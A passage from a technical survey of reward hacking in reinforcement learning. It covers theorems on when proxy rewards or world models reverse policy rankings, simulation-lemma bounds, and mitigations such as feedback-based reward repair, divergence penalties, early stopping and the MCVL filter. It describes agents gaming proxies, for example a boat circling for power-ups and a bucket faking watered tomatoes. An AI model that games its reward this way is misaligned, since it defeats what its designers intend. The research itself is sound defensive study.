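For the other direction, suppose that a non-trivial model T ties π and π′, and another model T′ separates them. Along the straight line from T to T′, the difference in value between π and π′ is a ratio of polynomials in the distance from T. It is non-zero at T′, so it is zero at only finitely many points on the line. A small enough step from T towards T′ therefore gives a model that separates π and π′. If the step is small enough, the new model also preserves all the strict preferences of T. It breaks a tie and reverses nothing, so it forms the required pair with T.

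The three-policy counterexample fails this test because no model ties any two of its policies. The list in which only one probability varies fails because only trivial models have ties. The four deterministic policies with the reward (0, 3, 2, 2) pass because the model in which every action leads to a random state ties π00 with π01.

This criterion reduces the question to finding one tie, but the search still covers all transition models. A complete answer would let a designer determine the result directly from the rewards and policies. The preprint describes a clean guarantee as unlikely, because value is not linear in the transition probabilities. It suggests starting with special cases, such as deterministic policies in linear Markov decision processes, where the transition probabilities have a linear structure.

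The criterion also does not settle the designer's problem, in which one of the two models is fixed as the true one. The path result gives a sufficient condition for that problem, but the condition may not be necessary.

### Whether exploitation implies hacking

Under the heading "Exploitation implies hacking", the preprint also proposes that if two transition models are exploitable under a reward R, then some second reward R′ is hackable with respect to R under the first model. The proof takes an exploiting pair of policies where π ranks above π′ under the first model. It then uses the previous section's reward, R′ = F(π′) − F(π), where F gives each policy's visit counts under the first model.

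The proof never uses the second model. It needs only two policies that the first model ranks strictly, so the same conclusion holds for every non-trivial model, whether or not another model can exploit it. The proof would also work with −R in place of R′.

In the three-policy counterexample, no two models are exploitable on its list of policies. Yet in the environment where action a leads to state a, the construction with π = π01 and π′ = π10 gives the reward (−1, 1, 1, −1). Under this reward, π01 has a value of −2 and π10 has a value of 2, so the reward is hackable with respect to (1, 0, 0, 1). The proposition is correct, but it amounts to the fact that any non-trivial reward is hackable with respect to some other reward.

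A more informative link would find a reward that, in the real environment, ranks the whole list as the world model does. The world model would then be exploitable exactly when that reward is hackable. Such a reward always exists if the policies' true visit counts are linearly independent, because the equations

R′ · F(π) = value of π in the world model,

one for each policy, then have a solution.

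For example, take the world model in which every action leads to a random state, with the reward (0, 3, 2, 2). It gives π00, π01, π10 and π11 values of 2, 2, 5 and 5. In the real environment, the reward (2/3, 3, 2, 4/3) matches the first three values but gives π11 a value of 3.5. No other reward can fix this, because the visit counts of π11 depend linearly on those of the other three policies, so every reward that matches the first three values also gives π11 a value of 3.5. Abel and colleagues proved more generally that no reward function of the kind used here can express certain orderings of behaviours.

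The converse, that hacking implies exploitation, is false. The preprint's counterexample uses the two reward functions from the previous section, one rewarding action 0 and the other rewarding action 1, with the policy set {π00, π11}.

The policies and rewards in this counterexample do not depend on the state, so the counterexample belongs to the second degenerate case. Adding π01 and π10 to the list makes exploitation possible. Under the reward for action 0, π01 earns 1 at each visit to state 0, and π10 earns 1 at each visit to state 1. If every action leads to state 0, their values are 1.5 and 0.5. If every action leads to state 1, their values are 0.5 and 1.5, so the order of the two policies reverses.

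The converse also fails outside the degenerate cases. For the earlier list of π00, π01 and π10, the rewards (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) add up to 1 at every step, so a policy's value under the second is 2 minus its value under the first. The two rewards rank the three policies in opposite orders and are hackable. But each reward produces the same ranking under every transition model, so no two models are exploitable under either reward.

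## What can be guaranteed when exact safety is out of reach

On a large policy set, every non-trivial imperfect proxy or world model reverses the order of some pair of policies, but the reversals may be tiny. A designer who can accept small reversals needs to know how large they can get.

### Tolerating small reversals

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models ε-exploitable on a policy set if the set contains policies π and π′ with

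J1(π) − J1(π′) > ε and J2(π′) − J2(π) > ε.

Otherwise they are ε-unexploitable. Setting ε to 0 gives back the strict definition.

To limit the size of reversals, we first limit how much a policy's value can differ between the two models. The standard result is the simulation lemma, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves its tightest form. We assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so all values lie between 0 and the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ). For each state and action, the two models' next-state probabilities differ on some share of the total probability. The model error δ is the largest such share.

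Run the same policy in both models from the same state. After one step, the two distributions over states share at least 1 − δ of their probability, and after t steps they share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Only the rest can earn different rewards, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Adding up the discounted differences gives a bound on the difference in value:

B = Σₜ γᵗ (1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

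The original lemma in effect adds another δ at every step, so the differing share eventually exceeds 1, which is impossible. The lemma therefore gives a larger bound, h(h − 1)δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, no value can exceed 100, the original bound is 99, and the tight bound is 49.7.

Now suppose that a pair of policies makes the models ε-exploitable. Adding the two inequalities in the definition and rearranging gives

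(J1(π) − J2(π)) + (J2(π′) − J1(π′)) > 2ε.

Each bracket is at most B, so B must be greater than ε. If B is at most ε, the models are therefore ε-unexploitable on every policy set. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is 20, so H is 11, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.909. The preprint also gives a simpler rule, h < √(ε/δ), which allows horizons below 10 here.

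| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 | for ε = 1 | for ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37.4 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 105.6 |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 | 101 | 321.8 |

The tolerance ε is in units of the largest one-step reward. With a horizon of 16.5, a reversal of 10 is more than half the largest possible value, so the top right entry offers little protection. At γ = 0.99, keeping reversals below 1 requires a model error of about one in ten thousand.

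No general formula can allow a longer horizon. The preprint shows this with an agent that earns 1 per step until it falls into a state where it earns nothing. In the first model, action 0 is safe and action 1 leads to the fall with probability δ. In the second model, the two actions swap roles. With δ = 0.01 and h = 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10, so the better of these two policies in one model is the worse one in the other.

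### How cautious the bound is

Most pairs of models do better than this worst case. The preprint compares the bound with the actual reversals in its three-state environment at γ = 0.9, where no value can exceed 10.

| Second model | δ | Largest actual reversal | Tight bound | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
| exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |
| exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |

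The actual reversals seem to be those among policies that use the same action probabilities in every state, since the first model is equivalent to the true one only for those policies. The full set of stationary policies may contain larger reversals. Even so, the bounds give little information about models this inaccurate. The model with the larger δ has the smaller reversal, so δ is a poor guide to which of two bad models is worse.

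The bound is similarly loose for the world model with one wrong transition, from the section on the proof for large sets. That model has δ = 0.5 and h = 2, and its rewards run from 0 to 3, so the bound must be multiplied by 3, which gives 2. The largest actual reversal is one third. It occurs between π01, which has a true value of 2 and a learned value of 1.33, and a policy that takes action 1 with probability 2/17 in state 0 and never in state 1. The second policy is worth 1.67 under both models.

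This example also shows a weakness of the definition. The two models are ε-unexploitable for ε = 1/3, yet an agent can lose almost twice that much. If it switches from π01 to a policy worth 1.34 under both models, it gains 0.01 in the world model and loses 0.66 in reality. The definition allows this because one of the two gaps is small. Lobel and Parr give the bound that a designer needs here. The best policy in the world model has a true value at most 2B below the best possible. For δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the loss is at most 2.

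The safe horizon is harder to use than to calculate. Since δ is the largest error over all states and actions, a single action that the agent has never tried can raise it to 1. The safe horizon then falls to 1 + ε, however accurate the rest of the model is. A designer can shorten the planning horizon by using a lower discount factor, and the preprint notes that this agrees with earlier advice to plan less far ahead when data are scarce. But the guarantee then applies to short-term value, which can rank policies differently, as the three-state example with random restarts showed.

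### Errors in rewards grow more slowly

The same argument applies to rewards. If a proxy is within η of the true reward for every state and action, each policy's value is off by at most ηh, where h is the horizon, so no reversal can exceed ηh.

A wrong transition does more damage because it also changes what happens afterwards. The model can be wrong with probability δ at each of the roughly h steps that matter, and each mistake can change later reward by up to about h. The possible reversal therefore grows roughly as δh² until it approaches its maximum, h. The original simulation lemma already gives both growth rates for errors in value. Neither paper extends them to reversals of rewards, but doing so only requires adding two inequalities used above.

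| Effective horizon | Largest reversal from a reward error of 0.001 | Largest reversal from a model error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |

At a horizon of 1,000, the model error can reverse a difference of half the largest possible value, while the reward error can reverse a difference of only a thousandth of it. Reward errors are often far larger than 0.001, however, so this doesn't make proxies safer than world models in general. A limit on the largest error is useless in many realistic cases of hacking, where Laidlaw and colleagues report that the proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

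### Comparing only two policies

A designer can also rule out reversals of any size for one comparison that matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this for a proxy that a person writes by hand and then corrects. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current proxy. It then shows a person pairs of trajectories (records of complete runs), one from the new policy and one from a fixed reference policy, and asks which is better. It uses the answers to learn a correction that it adds to the original proxy.

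Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method favours small ones. It is designed to leave the reward unchanged on pairs the original proxy already ranks correctly. On other pairs, it favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's, because hand-written proxies usually go wrong by rewarding something too much.

The guarantee applies once the optimal policy for the repaired proxy stays the same from one round to the next. That policy's true value is then at least the reference policy's, so the repaired proxy is unhackable on the set of these two policies. The proof needs several assumptions:

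- The person never makes a mistake and judges trajectories by regret, the value that their actions gave up compared with optimal actions.
- The two policies can produce only finitely many trajectories, and the person compares every pair.
- The repaired proxy agrees with all the answers so far, and the preference for small corrections fades over time.

The policy is optimal for the repaired proxy, so its trajectories have zero regret under that proxy, and no reference trajectory can have less. Because the policy has not changed since the last round, the person has already compared its trajectories with the reference policy's, and the repaired proxy agrees with those comparisons. So none of the policy's trajectories has more true regret than any reference trajectory. A policy's average regret is how far its value falls below the optimum, so the policy is at least as good as the reference.

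The theorem for large sets doesn't apply, because two policies are not a large set.

The experiments used four simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin, controlling a fleet of self-driving cars and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. On all four, the method matched or beat five alternatives, and its final policies beat the reference policy. In every task except the self-driving cars, it was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. The results are averages over only three random seeds.

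In these experiments, a computer supplied the preferences by comparing trajectories under the true reward, with random errors added. The errors break the first assumption, and with continuous actions nobody can compare every trajectory. The results are therefore evidence that the method works when the proof's assumptions don't hold, not a test of the proof. In the insulin task, training for longer on the final repaired proxy eventually made performance worse, which the two-policy guarantee does not rule out.

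### Staying close to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues build a similar comparison into their definition of hacking. They start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if its reward has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over state-action pairs, weighted by how often the base policy visits them. It is hackable if some optimal policy for it has a lower true value than the base policy.

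Under this definition, a designer can limit the harm by limiting how far the visit counts move. Divide each policy's visit counts by their total, and call the resulting shares μ for the new policy and μ₀ for the base policy. Their χ² divergence is

χ² = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1,

which is zero when the shares are the same. If the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits, then

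true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

Both gains are the improvement over the base policy per step, in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy.

We can see why by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder Z, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can move the average of Z by at most √χ². The remainder can therefore add at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² to the proxy, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

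The two-state environment provides an example of the bound, with true reward (0, 3, 2, 2), proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) and a base policy that tosses a fair coin at every step. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.92. Moving to π10 gives a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.89 standard deviations, so the true gain is at least (0.89 − 0.38)/0.92 = 0.55 standard deviations. This guarantees that total value rises by at least 1.2, and it actually rises by 1.5, from 3.5 to 5.

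This proxy is hackable in the strict sense, since it ranks the policy p from the third section above q, although q is truly better. The new definition avoids the impossibility theorem because it doesn't count pairs like this one, where neither policy is the base policy or optimal for the proxy.

The bound motivates maximising the proxy value minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The proxy gain and the penalty are both zero at the base policy, so the best policy for this objective never has lower true value than the base policy. But the right weight for the penalty depends on r, which the designer has to estimate, and an improvement isn't guaranteed.

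Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings, with five random seeds each. In one setting, they fine-tuned a language model and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward, with traffic and insulin values in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
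| traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without the penalty, optimising the proxy always did worse than the base policy, and with it the result was always better, though only slightly in the pandemic task. The figures are for the best penalty weight in each setting, and a designer without access to the true reward could not choose the weight this way. A second neural network estimated the divergence, so the proof applies only approximately to the experiments.

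Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead of visit counts. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but differ over many steps because a small change in each action can lead to very different states. In the insulin task, a penalty on action probabilities left the policy slightly worse than the base policy.

### Stopping before the true value can fall

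Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the proxy unchanged and limit how long the agent optimises it. They assume the designer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is, measured by the angle between the proxy and the true reward after removing from each the part that gives every policy the same value. This angle is zero exactly when the two rewards are equivalent.

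Suppose that the angle is at most θ, and consider a move from one policy to another. Divide the gain in proxy value by the distance between the two policies' visit counts. If the result is at least

sin θ × (length of the proxy's remaining part),

the move cannot lower the true value, whichever reward within the angle is the true one. Otherwise, some reward within the angle would make it a loss. The reason is geometric. A move raises a reward's value if it makes an angle of less than 90° with that reward. The true reward may point up to θ further away from the move than the proxy does, so the move is safe if its angle with the proxy is at most 90° − θ.

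In the two-state environment, the angle between (0, 3, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 2, 2) is about 22°, and the threshold is 0.83. Moving from the coin-tossing policy to π10 gains 2 in proxy value over a distance of 1, so it passes. Moving from q to p gains 0.4 over a distance of 0.96, so it fails, and it does lower the true value.

Training that always moves in the steepest direction gains less and less proxy value per unit of distance. At first it can move straight in the direction of the proxy. When it reaches the edge of the set of possible visit counts, it has to change direction, and the true value may begin to fall. The rule is to stop training before the first step that fails the test. The true value then never falls during training, and no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case.

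The guarantee covers only the policies that training visits before it stops. Hacking pairs still exist elsewhere in the policy set, as the impossibility theorem implies.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and random environments with up to 512 states. Across 30,400 combinations of environment and proxy, the true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without early stopping and in none with it. But stopping early also reduced reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment, because the rule has to protect against every reward function within the angle. If the designer underestimates the angle, the protection may disappear, and the agent can do as badly as if it had never stopped.

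### Filtering what the agent learns from

A penalty for leaving the base policy can also block improvements that the designer wants. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested in four grid worlds whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a hacking policy. In one grid world, no weight did so for any of ten random seeds. In the others, the share of seeds with a workable weight ranged from none to all, depending on the type of penalty and policy. This requirement is stricter than the one Laidlaw and colleagues prove they can meet, which is only to do no worse than the base policy.

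Their own method, MCVL, checks each experience an agent learns from. An experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. If the reward differs noticeably from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, MCVL trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then estimates the value of both resulting policies using the agent's current reward model and value estimates. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

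Suppose these estimates are within ϵ of the true value for both copies. If MCVL keeps an experience, the copy trained with it is at most 2ϵ worse than the other, because each estimate can be off by ϵ. For the same reason, MCVL never rejects an experience that would improve the true value by more than 2ϵ.

This guarantee doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because it allows small losses and assumes an estimate that is already close to the true value. It covers only one experience at a time, so the proof doesn't rule out many losses of up to 2ϵ adding up over a long training run.

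Opryshko and colleagues ran MCVL on seven tasks (four grid worlds and three simulated robots), with ten random seeds each. Ordinary training led to hacking, while MCVL performed about as well on the true reward as an agent trained on it directly. On the robot tasks, training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

Much of this success depends on what the agent learns beforehand. MCVL needs initial data free of hacking, and in the one grid world tested without this initial training, it did no better than ordinary training. An agent that kept its initial reward model fixed and used no filter also matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In a tomato-watering task, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only with a transition model that tracked the tomatoes' real state.

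The filter also cannot correct a reward that was wrong from the start. As Opryshko and colleagues point out, if the racing boat's reward model has already learned that power-ups are valuable, MCVL will accept the experiences that teach the boat to go round in circles.
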